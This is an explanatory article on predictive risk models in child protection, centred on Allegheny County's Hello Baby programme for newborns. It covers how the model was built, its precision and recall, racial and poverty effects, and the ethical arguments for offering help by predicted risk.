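# Using Risk Scores to Offer Families Help Instead of Investigating Them

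## Risk scores in child protection and in family support

A family risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely something bad is to happen in a particular family, such as a finding of child abuse, a child's entry into foster care or a spell of homelessness. The models use administrative data, which are records that public agencies routinely keep, such as birth certificates, benefit claims, jail bookings and shelter stays. Most of the models in child welfare help agencies decide whom to investigate, but a few help them decide which families to offer childcare, housing help, money or a home visitor first. Much of the argument over using scores to offer help is about whether agencies can keep that use separate from investigations.

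### How a report moves through child protection

In the United States, the child protection process usually starts with a phone call about a child to the local child protective services agency (CPS). The caller may be a neighbour, a relative or a mandated reporter, which is someone the law obliges to report suspected abuse or neglect, such as a teacher or nurse. The caller's allegation is called a report. In federal statistics, however, it is called a "referral", and "report" is used only for allegations that get past the first stage, which causes confusion.

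Hotline staff first screen the allegation, deciding whether it would count as abuse or neglect under state law and whether it contains enough information to act on. If they screen it out, CPS normally does nothing more. If they screen it in, a caseworker investigates or, in some states, offers an "alternative response", an assessment followed by services if the parent agrees. At the end of an investigation, the agency substantiates the allegation if the evidence supports it. In the most serious cases, the agency can ask a court to order removal, which puts the child in foster care.

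The federal *Child Maltreatment 2024* report, published in January 2026, has the latest national counts, for the year to September 2024. *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a post on the child welfare policy blog Child Welfare Monitor, summarises them. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. Of the children whose cases they then looked into, agencies found 15.8% to be victims (532,228 children, or 7.2 in every 1,000 nationally) and recorded a finding of "unsubstantiated" for 56.2%. The research organisation Child Trends (2026) counts 167,730 children who entered foster care that year.

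These counts measure what agencies did and only loosely reflect what happened to children. New Jersey substantiates maltreatment for 1.2 children per 1,000 and Maine for 15.4, but Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times as much abuse, as Child Welfare Monitor notes. Research the blog cites also suggests that a report alone predicts later reports, and a child's later development, almost as well as a substantiated report does. A model trained to predict substantiation or removal is therefore trained to predict an agency's decision.

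Poor families are heavily overrepresented in the child protection system. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) used New Zealand's linked records and found that 83% of children with a substantiated finding by age five had been on public benefits before age two. Children on benefits made up only about a quarter of the birth cohort, an estimate worked back from the 5.4% of all children who had a finding (Vaithianathan, *Vulnerable children*, 2012).

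Part of the explanation is that poverty makes family life harder and raises the real risk to children. Definitions also contribute, because neglect can mean a lack of food, clothing or decent housing. Neglect accounts for 65.4% of US victims, according to the Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026). Child Trends lists inadequate housing among the reasons for 12% of entries into foster care. Poor families also deal with more of the offices that keep records and employ mandated reporters, so officials notice more of their problems (surveillance bias). In a 2022 Associated Press article on the Pulitzer Center's site, critics of one risk-scoring model object that most of its data come from poor people.

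How much each of these contributes is disputed. Child Welfare Monitor considers the claim that neglect findings merely reflect poverty an ideology that has led agencies to screen out children who need protection. Race complicates the question further. In New York City, Black families are reported at seven times the rate of white families and are 13 times as likely to have a child removed, according to *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup.

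### What a predictive risk model does

A predictive risk model is a rule fitted to past records. Analysts take families whose outcome they know, such as the families of all children born in one year a decade ago, and use software to find the combination of recorded facts that best separates those who had the outcome from those who didn't. They test the rule on records held back from the fitting. The agency then applies the rule to today's families and gives each a score, often a rank from 1 to 20.

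An invented example shows how to judge such a rule. Suppose a town has 1,000 families, and CPS will remove a child from 50 of them over the next five years, a base rate of 5%. A model scores every family, and the town flags the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose 25 of those 100 go on to have a child removed. Precision, the share of flagged families who have the outcome, is then 25%. Recall, the share of families with the outcome whom the town flagged, is 25 of 50, or 50%. The town has flagged 75 families who will not have a child removed and missed 25 who will.

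Precision and recall both depend on whether the town flags 50 families or 200, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. Pairing each of the 50 families who will have a removal with each of the 950 who won't gives 47,500 pairs. If the family with the removal has the higher score in 36,100 of them, the AUC is 36,100 divided by 47,500, or 0.76. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

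A model can have a good AUC but very poor precision when the outcome is rare. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 families were going to have a child removed, and the model still caught half of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. It would flag 5 families correctly and 78 incorrectly. Precision would fall from 25% to 6%, though the model would rank families just as well as before.

### The New Zealand model

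Scoring families this way began as a way to offer them help. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked New Zealand's benefit records to its child protection records for 57,986 children who were born between January 2003 and June 2006 and had been on a benefit between the start of the pregnancy and age two. Their model produced a new score whenever a caregiver started a benefit, changed benefit or changed partner. The team started with 224 variables about the child, the caregiver and any partner, and kept 132. The original 224 included the caregiver's age, time on unemployment benefit and own history of abuse as a child. The team left out ethnicity after finding that it added very little.

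The AUC was 0.76. Among the tenth of benefit records with the highest scores, 47.8% involved a child with a substantiated finding by age five, compared with 1.7% in the lowest tenth and about one in eight among all scored children. Flagging the top tenth would have picked out 6.9% of the children on benefits but only 24.7% of the maltreated children among them, and about half of the flags would have been wrong.

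The paper proposed that a high score should trigger a voluntary early service. It estimated that an intensive nurse home-visiting programme, at £6,000 a family, would cost about £26,000 for each case of maltreatment avoided if it went to the top tenth by risk score, and £99,000 if it went to every child on benefits. Both estimates assume that the 46% reduction in maltreatment found in one evaluation applies at every level of risk. The paper left open whether scores might stigmatise people who had only applied for a benefit, and whether the agency should watch a high-risk family more closely if it turned the service down.

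New Zealand never put the birth score into use. The government raised the idea in a 2012 white paper, and officials at the Ministry of Social Development then planned a trial in which they would score all 60,000 children born in a year and check over two years whether the predictions came true. A briefing paper to the minister, Anne Tolley, acknowledged that the system could hold information about a child at very high risk without anyone acting on it. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015) quotes Tolley's written reply: "Not on my watch! These are children not lab rats." A later teaching case, Bukowitz and O'Loughlin's *Governing by the Algorithm* (2022), says the ministry had not intended the plan as the minister read it. But Vaithianathan also disliked the plan to observe without acting, and asked in RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) how officials would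 explain a tragedy they had predicted at birth.

The ministry withdrew the plan and turned to testing a model on children who had already been reported. Tolley thought the public would never accept the wider use, in which social workers would go door to door because of a prediction.

### Scoring families already under report

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, made the same choice at about the same time. It had an unusually complete data warehouse, and in 2014 it hired a team led by Vaithianathan to find a use for it. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) reports that the team and the county concluded the hotline was the most promising and ethical place to start. Screeners could already look up a family's records, but they had little time to do so and no consistent way of weighing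 what they found, so a father's criminal record might decide one case and go unnoticed in the next.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. When a report comes in, the screener looks up the names in the data warehouse, adds anyone else in the household and generates a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters only for the other reports, roughly four in five, which concern things like milder neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Before the tool, staff screened out 52% of these reports. Of the children in the reports they screened out, 53% were the subject of another report within two years and 5% entered foster care.

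Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool's score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. The model's prediction is narrower. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on harms that designers could spot before building a system, points out that the model predicts entry into foster care as a stand-in for maltreatment.

A Stanford team compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), low-scoring children became less likely to face an investigation and high-scoring children substantially more likely. Removals in the following six months fell. The gap in investigations between Black and white children shrank by about a third, though that change was not statistically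 significant. The county commissioned the study, the later period includes the first year of the pandemic, and other policies changed along with the tool, so the score may not account for all of these changes.

The people who use such scores may not rely on them much either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they ignored scores in the middle of the range, paid attention to extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to match a score.

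New York City uses a score later in the process. Its Administration for Children's Services (ACS) opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them. Since 2018, a model has chosen which ones. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), on day 10 of an investigation the model scores every child in the case for the likelihood of a substantiated finding of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and ranks the case by its highest-scoring child. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the score.

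The Markup obtained the agency's internal audit of an earlier version of the model, which used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. In the audit, the agency acknowledged that severe harm is so rare that the model's individual predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". This is the base-rate problem from the invented town. ACS didn't tell families or their lawyers about a flag, and it had not studied whether the extra review affected removals. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) argues that many of the inputs simply restate poverty as bad parenting. Its list of inputs comes from the earlier version, and ACS has since retrained the model on cases from 2012 to 2022. The city's disclosure doesn't list the current variables, so outsiders cannot tell how far the complaint still holds.

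### Scoring families in order to help them

The same New York agency also runs a model in which a high score can lead to a conversation about housing. Since April 2023 it has ranked families who already receive its preventive services by their predicted chance of applying for a homeless shelter within a year, and it uses the ranking as one way to decide whom to consider for 100 housing vouchers.

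The proposal to use risk scores to offer help extends scoring to families whom often nobody has reported. After Allegheny County began scoring hotline calls, its leaders asked whether they could use similar methods to reach families "BEFORE they reach the breaking point", according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby*. The county now runs a support programme for parents of newborns on that basis, also called Hello Baby. Mistakes have different consequences in a support programme, because a wrongly flagged family receives an offer it can refuse instead of a possible visit from an investigator. *AI Mismatches* argues that a support model can therefore be useful with only moderate accuracy. But offering support this way also means running the records of many more people through a model, most of whom have never had anything to do with CPS.

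Supporters of using risk scores to offer help argue that when home visitors and vouchers are scarce, a model can identify the families most in need sooner than a waiting list can, with little harm to anyone who gets an offer by mistake. Opponents of any scoring answer that a government list of risky parents is surveillance whatever its purpose, and that it will draw in families whom officials would otherwise have left alone, an effect known as net-widening. Others would offer help without scoring individuals, to every family, to whole neighbourhoods or to anyone who asks.

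## How one support model works: Hello Baby in Allegheny County

Hello Baby is a voluntary programme for parents of newborns in Allegheny County, which has about 13,000 births a year. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) launched it in September 2020 in the Mon Valley, an area with about a quarter of the county's population, and extended it to the whole county in October 2022. Any new parent can use it. A predictive risk model determines which parents an outreach worker contacts personally, and which of those can get the most expensive help, such as rent and emergency childcare.

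DHS wanted to reach families that nobody had reported to child protection. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023), children under three accounted for almost 80% of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect between 2009 and 2016, and in about half of those cases nobody had reported the family beforehand. The hotline score can't identify these families, and prevention services weren't reaching many of them either. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, found that only about 15% of children born in the county received any prevention service, and that the vast majority of those in home-visiting programmes did not come from families with high or complex needs.

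### From the maternity ward to the first text message

Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, describe a process that starts in the hospital, where staff tell mothers that DHS will use its records about them to decide which services to offer, and explain how to opt out. A parent who opts out of the scoring can still ask for help or get a referral from a doctor or nurse.

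DHS receives birth records from the state a few times a month. Staff use them to print address labels and mail each mother a postcard with a deadline for opting out. The 2020 methodology paper puts the deadline at 20 days after the mailing, while Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* gives parents two weeks from the postcard's arrival. Parents can opt out on the programme's website or by phone, and need to give little more than the mother's and child's dates of birth.

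The county could have asked parents to opt in instead. In Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*, the DHS official Amy Malen says that very few people opt in to anything, mostly because they don't read the form. The same problem affects an opt-out, because a parent who doesn't read forms may not read postcards either, and DHS will then score the family without the parent realising it.

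After the deadline, DHS runs the model in weekly batches. Most babies are four to six weeks old by then. The software searches the county's data warehouse for the parents named on the birth certificate and calculates a score from the birth record and whatever else it finds. Each score from 1 to 20 covers 5% of births, and 20 is the highest risk. DHS scores a family once for each birth and doesn't revise the score if the family's situation changes.

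The score places the family in one of three tiers. Families in the lowest tier hear nothing more unless they get in touch. For families in the other two, DHS creates an electronic referral with the parents' names, address, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, but without the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues write in the methodology paper that the referral is labeled so the worker knows it came from the model, but the county told parents in its FAQ that nothing would indicate this.

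During the pilot, the community agency that would provide the services also made the first contact. In August 2022 the county gave that job to four outreach teams, according to Chris Lysy's *How Allegheny County Tried to Reach Families Before the Crisis*. Lysy's piece is a web adaptation of an interview-based account in *Child Welfare Community Collaborations Cohort 2 Grantee Profiles* (2024), from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that helped pay for Hello Baby's first five years. An outreach worker tries five times to reach the mother, starting with a text message that links to the programme's website. Tara Law, who does this work for DHS, usually texts back and forth with a mother before they speak, and offers to get her diapers or wipes straight away.

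Staff in the pilot phoned parents using a script, Allegheny County DHS's *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020), in which parents learn what the score predicts only if they keep asking. To "Why are you calling me?", the worker replies that the county can't afford to offer these services to every new parent, so it is offering them to selected families. To "Why was I selected?", the worker replies that DHS looks at the services a family has used to see whether Hello Baby "might be right for you". Only when the parent asks a third question, about how they got onto the list, does the worker mention the predictive risk model and explain that it shows how likely a family is to become involved with child welfare. On its website for parents, Hello Baby attributes the selection to "assessments and community referrals" and puts the details behind a link meant for researchers and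 journalists.

The script also has workers tell parents that they see only names and contact details. This wasn't accurate for Healthy Start, the community agency that serves the top tier. Under the policy in Allegheny County DHS's *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020), its staff can use a county application called ClientView to look up a family's child welfare history and other service records as soon as a referral arrives. Some community members had asked that workers hear the family's own story first, but the county and its partners decided that staff would engage families better if they knew the background.

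Some families enter the programme without being identified by the model. Hospital staff, child welfare workers and publicly funded childcare providers can refer families who consent, and parents can refer themselves, though few do. Hospital referrals began during the pandemic, when Healthy Start ran a reduced version of the programme from April to August 2020, before the full launch. Hospitals referred 345 families, of whom 239 got support by phone and text. Law, who sees both sets of referrals, finds that hospital workers identify many of the same families as the model but miss some who need help. DHS cites this as evidence that the model works, but doesn't report how many families both identified.

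### What each tier offers

Parents in the Universal tier, by far the largest, get an information bag at the hospital and can use a website of local services and a 24-hour phone and chat line. They can also sign up with NurturePA, whose volunteer mentors answer their questions by text message.

The Family Support tier works through the county's Family Centers, which numbered 22 in 2023. These are neighbourhood centres with playgroups, parenting classes and supplies such as diapers and formula. Staff can arrange home visits, help with a job search or an application for a childcare subsidy, and drive a parent to a medical appointment. Any family can walk in, but families in this tier get a call first.

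A family in the Priority tier gets its own team for up to three years. At Healthy Start, the team consists of a social worker, called a navigator, and a family engagement specialist, a peer from a similar background. They write a plan with the parents, revisit it every 90 days, and try to get the family into childcare, housing or treatment faster. Since 2022 some families have instead gone to Family Check-Up, a University of Pittsburgh programme in which a family coach interviews and assesses the family, then discusses the findings with the parents.

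Priority families can also get emergency childcare and, in some cases, help with rent and utility bills. The neediest have had prepared meals delivered twice a week for six weeks, which the county later extended to families with moderate needs. Latasha, a mother in DHS's 2023 update, told hospital staff she was struggling to afford food and childcare, then worried she might lose her children for saying so. Hello Baby sent her a gift basket. She later got counselling for postpartum depression and, after she became homeless, a first rent payment and beds for her children. Some staff and community members objected that this kind of help was a temporary fix and built dependency. DHS kept and expanded the help, citing research on the benefits to infants' brain development.

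### Building the model

Vaithianathan and colleagues built the model from the records of 52,520 children born to county residents between 2012 and 2015. By age three, 952 of these children, or 18.1 per 1,000, had entered foster care. For each birth, the team assembled 459 facts, or features, that the county already held about the child, the mother and the father. Many are the same measure taken over different periods, such as a mother's days in a homeless shelter in the past year, in the past two years and ever.

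| Data source | Examples | Features tried | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth records | Birthweight; mother's age, education and smoking | 86 | 22 |
| Child welfare | Past reports that name a parent, as alleged abuser or as childhood victim | 104 | 17 |
| Courts | Months with an active case | 120 | 11 |
| Homeless services | Days in a shelter | 79 | 7 |
| Assisted housing | Months in public housing | 40 | 1 |
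| Juvenile probation | Months on probation as a minor | 20 | 0 |
| County jail | Months with a jail booking | 10 | 0 |

The final model has 59 features. The table's last column omits one, which marks births where the county couldn't link the father to its records.

The team cut the list with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. An ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up a family's weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With 459 features, it would fit chance patterns in these records as well as real ones. LASSO chooses the weights b₁ to b₄₅₉ that give the smallest prediction error while keeping |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₉| below a fixed limit. Features that don't improve the predictions enough get a weight of exactly zero, and a lower limit leaves fewer features.

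The team tried 100 values for the limit. For each, they repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the training records and checked it on the remaining tenth. They trained on 39,365 births and held back 13,155 for the final test, keeping siblings in the same group so that family details from training couldn't inflate the test results. More complex methods, such as random forests, were barely more accurate and were harder to run.

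The list of features doesn't show what drives any one score. Many of the features overlap, so LASSO's choice among them is partly arbitrary. For example, if the father is unknown, all his other features are automatically zero, so nobody can isolate the effect of an unknown father on the score. The county gives out the weights on request, but a parent couldn't learn from them which fact mattered most.

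The team tried predicting new reports, case openings and removals for physical abuse alone before settling on removal from home for any reason by the child's third birthday. They chose this outcome because it best separated high-risk from low-risk families, the programme hoped to prevent it, and it requires a court's involvement. The court's involvement only partly answers the objection that these models predict an agency's decisions, since the agency brings the case.

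The team checked the scores against events that don't depend on the agency's judgement. The records showed 93 children who had died from violence or an accident, or had nearly died from maltreatment. About 21 of them were in the top 5% of scores, so these events were 5.5 times as common in that group as among all other children. The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.4 to 9.0), and the category mixes drownings and other accidents with abuse. Still, this is the best evidence that the scores reflect danger to children and not only the agency's habits.

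### Race, Medicaid and poverty

The team left race out of the model because it added no predictive power in testing and community members worried that it would build in bias. They also left out physical and mental health records, because the county holds these only for people covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. If the model had used them, it would have included a mother's visits to a psychiatrist if Medicaid covered them but not if private insurance did.

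The county calls the remaining data "universal", meaning that they come from systems that record rich and poor alike, as courts and birth certificates do. But the model's 59 features also include whether the mother received food from WIC, a federal nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children, whether private insurance paid for the delivery, and how long she had lived in public housing. Although the model has no data on a poor mother's medical history, these features are good indicators of which mothers are poor.

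The model leaves out race, but non-white children were 27% of births and 56% of the top 5% of scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues argue that when a high score brings an offer of help, the fairest test is whether white and non-white families in the same tier face similar risks. On a broad measure of adversity (a child welfare case, homelessness, or the mother's jailing or death), the rates were similar, at 40% for white families and 38% for non-white families. But the model predicts removal, and there the rates differed. In the top 5%, 25% of white children entered foster care, compared with 16% of non-white children. This gap matters less if the tier brings only help than if it brings scrutiny.

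### One year's births

The model ranks births very well, with an AUC of 0.93 on the held-back births, compared with 0.76 for the New Zealand model. Some of that gap exists because the New Zealand team scored only families on benefits, while Allegheny County scores every birth, including thousands with almost no risk. In the 70% of test births that fell into the Universal tier, fewer than 1 child in 1,000 entered foster care by age three.

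In an average year of the study, the county had 13,130 births, and 238 of those children entered foster care by age three. The 5% with the highest risk scores are about 656 families. About 131 of them (19.9%, the precision) go on to have a child removed, and 525 do not. About 108 removals happen in families outside this group (107 or 109, depending on which published rate is used). The group accounts for 54.1% of all removals (the recall).

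The 2025 article has recall and precision swapped in its abstract and in a results table, which give recall as 19.9% and precision as 54.1%. If precision were 54.1%, about 355 of the 656 families would have a child removed, but the whole county has only 238 removals from a year's births. The article's discussion of its results, the methodology paper and the FAQ all use the two terms correctly.

The model's precision for removal is 19.9%, so about four in five flagged families did not have a child removed. Even a perfect model would reach only 36%, because there were 238 removals and 656 places. Many of the families without a removal had other serious problems. About 39% of the top 5% had at least one of the adversities in the broad measure within three years, which leaves roughly 400 families a year with none. These figures come from the team that built the model, and two of its members,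 Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, disclose ongoing funding for their work with the county.

Families whom nobody has reported were a large part of the reason for the programme, but it isn't clear how well the model finds them. DHS expected about 40% of the families in the top tier to already have an active child welfare case when the baby was born. Seventeen of the model's 59 features come from past reports and cases, which can't help it identify a family that has none. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2025 article gives precision or recall separately for families with no child welfare record.

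### A wider top tier

These accuracy figures all describe the top 5% of families, who made up the whole Priority tier in 2020. In a federal grant application, Allegheny County DHS (2020) had planned to reserve priority care for that group. After analysing its data and listening to community feedback, the county later concluded that families scoring 19 were much like those scoring 20 and opened the tier to both, which doubled it to about 1,300 families a year. The Family Support tier has shrunk from the next 25% of births in the 2020 design to scores 17 and 18. DHS now contacts the top 20% of families instead of the 30% in the original design.

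Vaithianathan and colleagues give no precision or recall for the top 10%, but their other figures set limits on both. In the 2020 design, the Family Support tier covered scores 15 to 19 and contained 42.6% of removals, or about 101 a year. Because risk rises with the score, families at 19 must account for at least a fifth of these, or about 20, and could account for all 101. Adding the 131 removals at score 20 gives between 151 and 232 among the 1,313 families in the top 10%. Precision is therefore between 12% and 18%, and recall is at least 63%. Compared with score 20 alone, the top 10% includes more of the families who will have a child removed, but its precision is lower. These estimates assume that the model ranks today's births as well as it ranked those of 2012 to 2015.

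Since autumn 2023 the county has also used a second version of the model for families that hospitals refer. This version needs no birth records, so DHS can score a family and send it to the right service as soon as the referral arrives, instead of waiting weeks for the birth certificate. But birth records supplied 22 of the original 59 features, and DHS published no accuracy figures when it announced the change.

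Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that 1,830 families enrolled in Hello Baby in the year to June 2025 and 3,166 were active. The federal grant ended in September 2024, and the county now pays for the programme partly with state child welfare money.

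## The case for offering help by predicted risk

Supporters of programmes like Hello Baby point out that intensive help is scarce. Allegheny County can't give each of its 13,000 newborns a social worker and help with the rent, so it has to choose which families to help. A county that doesn't use a model still has to choose, through waiting lists, staff referrals or an income limit. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the county has an ethical obligation to put the families with the greatest concentration of risks first, and that the county's own records are the best way to find them.

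The philosopher Tim Dare (2013) had already reasoned this way about the New Zealand birth score in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*. He wrote that every attempt to prevent maltreatment has missed children in danger and disrupted families who would never have harmed their children. A model will make both errors too, so the ethical questions are "essentially and unavoidably comparative" and depend on whether it makes these errors less often than other methods do.

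One of those other methods is to offer more to everyone. New Zealand already offers every family 12 health checks by nurses and community health workers before a child turns five. Dare thought these visits were not intensive enough to prevent much maltreatment. Making them intensive would be expensive, and most of the money would go to families whose children were at no special risk, because few children are maltreated. It might also make parents wary of the nurses. Dare doubted that the state should put so many untroubled families through an intensive programme even if it had the money. Dare recommended keeping the universal checks and adding intensive help for children at high risk.

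This reasoning assumes a fixed budget. It is strongest for expensive help, such as a dedicated social worker for three years, and much weaker for anything a government could afford to give every newborn.

Dare also quotes an estimate that targeting could prevent 280 cases of maltreatment, which is roughly what a calculation for one year's births gives. New Zealand has about 60,000 births a year, so a 5.4% rate gives 3,240 children with a maltreatment finding by age five. About 37% of them, or 1,200, would have had risk scores in the top 20%. If half of those families accepted help, and the help prevented 46% of cases, it would prevent about 280 cases. The 5.4% and 37% come from New Zealand's records, but the acceptance rate is an assumption and the 46% comes from an American nurse-visiting trial.

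### Families whom other methods miss

Programmes have usually found families by waiting for them to ask, relying on professionals to refer them, setting eligibility rules or giving parents a questionnaire. Vaithianathan and colleagues argue that each method misses many of the families in the greatest difficulty.

Few parents come forward for help. The Family Centers served as few as 3% of all county newborns, a minority of the 15% who received any prevention service. Professionals refer the families they already know, and busy services tend to fill their places with people who are easy to engage. In New Zealand, most of the children in an intensive home-visiting programme did not come from the families at highest predicted risk. But that finding relies on a model's ranking to measure need, so it can't be evidence that the ranking is right.

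Waiting for a report to CPS also misses many families, because nobody had made one in over half of the county's deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk* (Wiseman, 2024) quotes Erin Dalton, the director of DHS, as saying that the agency could make perfect child welfare decisions and "still miss half the opportunities to protect babies and support families".

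Dalton's point is a good reason to look beyond the hotline, but no one yet knows how well the model finds these particular families. The large majority of families have never been reported, which makes the few in danger hard to pick out. The statistic also has more than one explanation. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that reports may lead to protection, which would leave unreported children at greater risk. But they think it equally plausible that many of these families had visible needs and nobody offered them enough help in time.

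Questionnaires can be long and invasive, and parents, especially those with a criminal record, may hide their difficulties out of shame or fear. A model uses facts the county already holds, so nobody has to ask a mother in a maternity ward whether she has been in jail. But she can't withhold individual facts from the model, as she could by skipping questions on a form. She can only opt out of the scoring altogether.

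Targeting poor neighbourhoods also leaves people out. Child Welfare Monitor reports the county's reasoning that drug use, mental illness and violence between partners occur at every income level, so a programme confined to poor areas will miss many families who need it. But the model gives few better-off families high scores. Medicaid paid for 28% of the births in the research data but for 88% of those in the top 5% of scores (2,322 of 2,626). The model mainly sorts poor families by risk, which may still be useful, but it achieves less than finding hidden need across the whole county would.

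### What a wrong flag costs

The supporters' other main argument is that a mistaken offer of help harms a family much less than a mistaken investigation. Vaithianathan and colleagues call mistaken offers "unlikely to be harmful" to families and see the wasted place in the program as the main drawback. They worry more about the family the model misses, which gets too little help while its child comes to harm.

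Dare made the argument by comparing the New Zealand score with the PSA test, a blood test doctors once used to screen healthy men for prostate cancer. About 75% of the men whose results reached the usual threshold for a biopsy did not have cancer. According to the estimates Dare cites, screening 1,000 men for a decade led to 100 to 120 biopsies after false alarms and prevented at most one death. About a third of the men who had a biopsy suffered at least moderately unpleasant symptoms. Many medical bodies came to advise against routine screening. The New Zealand score looked better because a smaller share of its flags would be wrong, 63% in the top 20% of scores, and a wrong flag would lead to an offer of help instead of a biopsy.

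Hello Baby has only the second advantage. About 80% of the families in its top 5% did not go on to have a child removed, so its flags are wrong more often than the PSA test's. Removal is much rarer than a substantiated finding, though, and many of the families had other serious problems. Dare thought that even wrongly flagged families might benefit from the help. Still, with so many wrong flags, the case for offering help this way depends heavily on the offer being harmless.

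A little algebra shows how heavily. Let V be the good done by reaching a family that would otherwise lose its child, H the harm done by flagging a family that wouldn't, and p the precision. Leaving aside the cost of the service, flagging does more good than harm when

p × V > (1 − p) × H, or H ÷ V < p ÷ (1 − p).

With a precision of 19.9%, the right-hand side is about 0.25, so the harm of a wrong flag must be less than a quarter of the good done by a right one. For the wider top tier that Hello Baby now uses, where precision is probably between 12% and 18%, the limit falls to between about a fifth and a seventh. An investigation could easily fail this test. A text message offering free diapers passes it comfortably, unless accepting the offer exposes the family to a report or the help does so little good that V is close to zero. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about those two possibilities.

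The same reasoning explains why supporters judge racial fairness by whether white and non-white children in the same tier have similar risk. In Allegheny County, 3.0% of non-white children and 1.4% of white children entered foster care by age three. Researchers have proved that when base rates differ like this, an imperfect model can't have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates for the two groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues choose equally reliable flags because a high score leads to help. They would give equal error rates more weight if a high score led to punishment.

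The county's figures imply that among children who were never removed, roughly 9% of non-white children had scores in the top 5%, compared with about 2% of white children. If a high score led to an investigation, these non-white children's families would be investigated about four times as often as the white children's families. Because it leads to an offer of help instead, supporters can describe the same gap as about four times the chance of getting help.

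Dare recognised that wrongly flagging a family could harm it. People on benefits already face prejudice, and Dare warned that an "at risk" label could add to it. The added stress and isolation might even make maltreatment more likely. Dare judged the New Zealand model ethically justified only if officials followed 17 recommendations. Accepting help had to be voluntary, any intervention had to be the minimum that would work, and only senior, trained staff were to see the risk information. Dare also cited European researchers who thought it acceptable to describe families as a "high priority for services" but stigmatising to label them "high risk".

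### The duty to use a more accurate tool

Some supporters go further and argue that refusing to use a good model would be wrong. Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a social work scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed Allegheny County's hotline tool before its launch. In its reply, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017) highlighted their view that not using a tool more accurate than current decisions would raise "significant ethical issues". Their review concerned investigations, but the argument also applies to offers of help. If a county has to choose which families to help, and one method finds more of the children who will come to harm, it needs a reason to prefer one that finds fewer.

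Newspapers have reported this conclusion as the finding of an independent review. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against unnecessary removals, calls "independent" a stretch. Dare worked at the University of Auckland, where Vaithianathan's team had built the New Zealand model.

For Hello Baby the county commissioned two other reviewers, Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (Daro, 2019) describes prevention as a balance among child safety, healthy child development and parental autonomy, which often compete. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied to each reviewer's recommendations in *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Daro was not a complete outsider either. Vaithianathan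 and colleagues say the programme follows a prevention framework that Daro co-wrote, and the county later hired Chapin Hall to help evaluate the programme. These ties don't make the reviewers' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give little weight to the word "independent" and to judge the arguments on their merits.

### The comparison with simpler rules

The duty to use the more accurate tool exists only if the model is more accurate than the alternatives. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested this by comparing the 5% of births with the highest scores to two groups of similar size chosen by simpler methods, one drawn at random from births that Medicaid paid for and the other made up of all births to mothers aged 19 or under. The table gives the relative risk of each outcome, which is its rate among the chosen families divided by its rate among all the others.

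| Outcome | Model's top 5% | Random Medicaid births | Teenage mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child removed by age three | 22.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| CPS case opened | 13.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Mother jailed | 30.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Child died, any cause | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Child died from violence or accident, or nearly died from maltreatment | 5.54 (3.41 to 9.00) | 2.83 (1.54 to 5.20) | 3.26 (1.78 to 5.96) |

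The model does better on every outcome, and much better on removals. The last row matters most because it depends least on an agency's decisions, but the evidence there is thinner. Of the 93 deaths and near-deaths in that row, the model's top 5% included about 21, while each simple rule would have included about a dozen, a difference of roughly nine children over four years of births. The 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) overlap, and Vaithianathan and colleagues mark the differences in the other four rows as statistically significant, but not this one.

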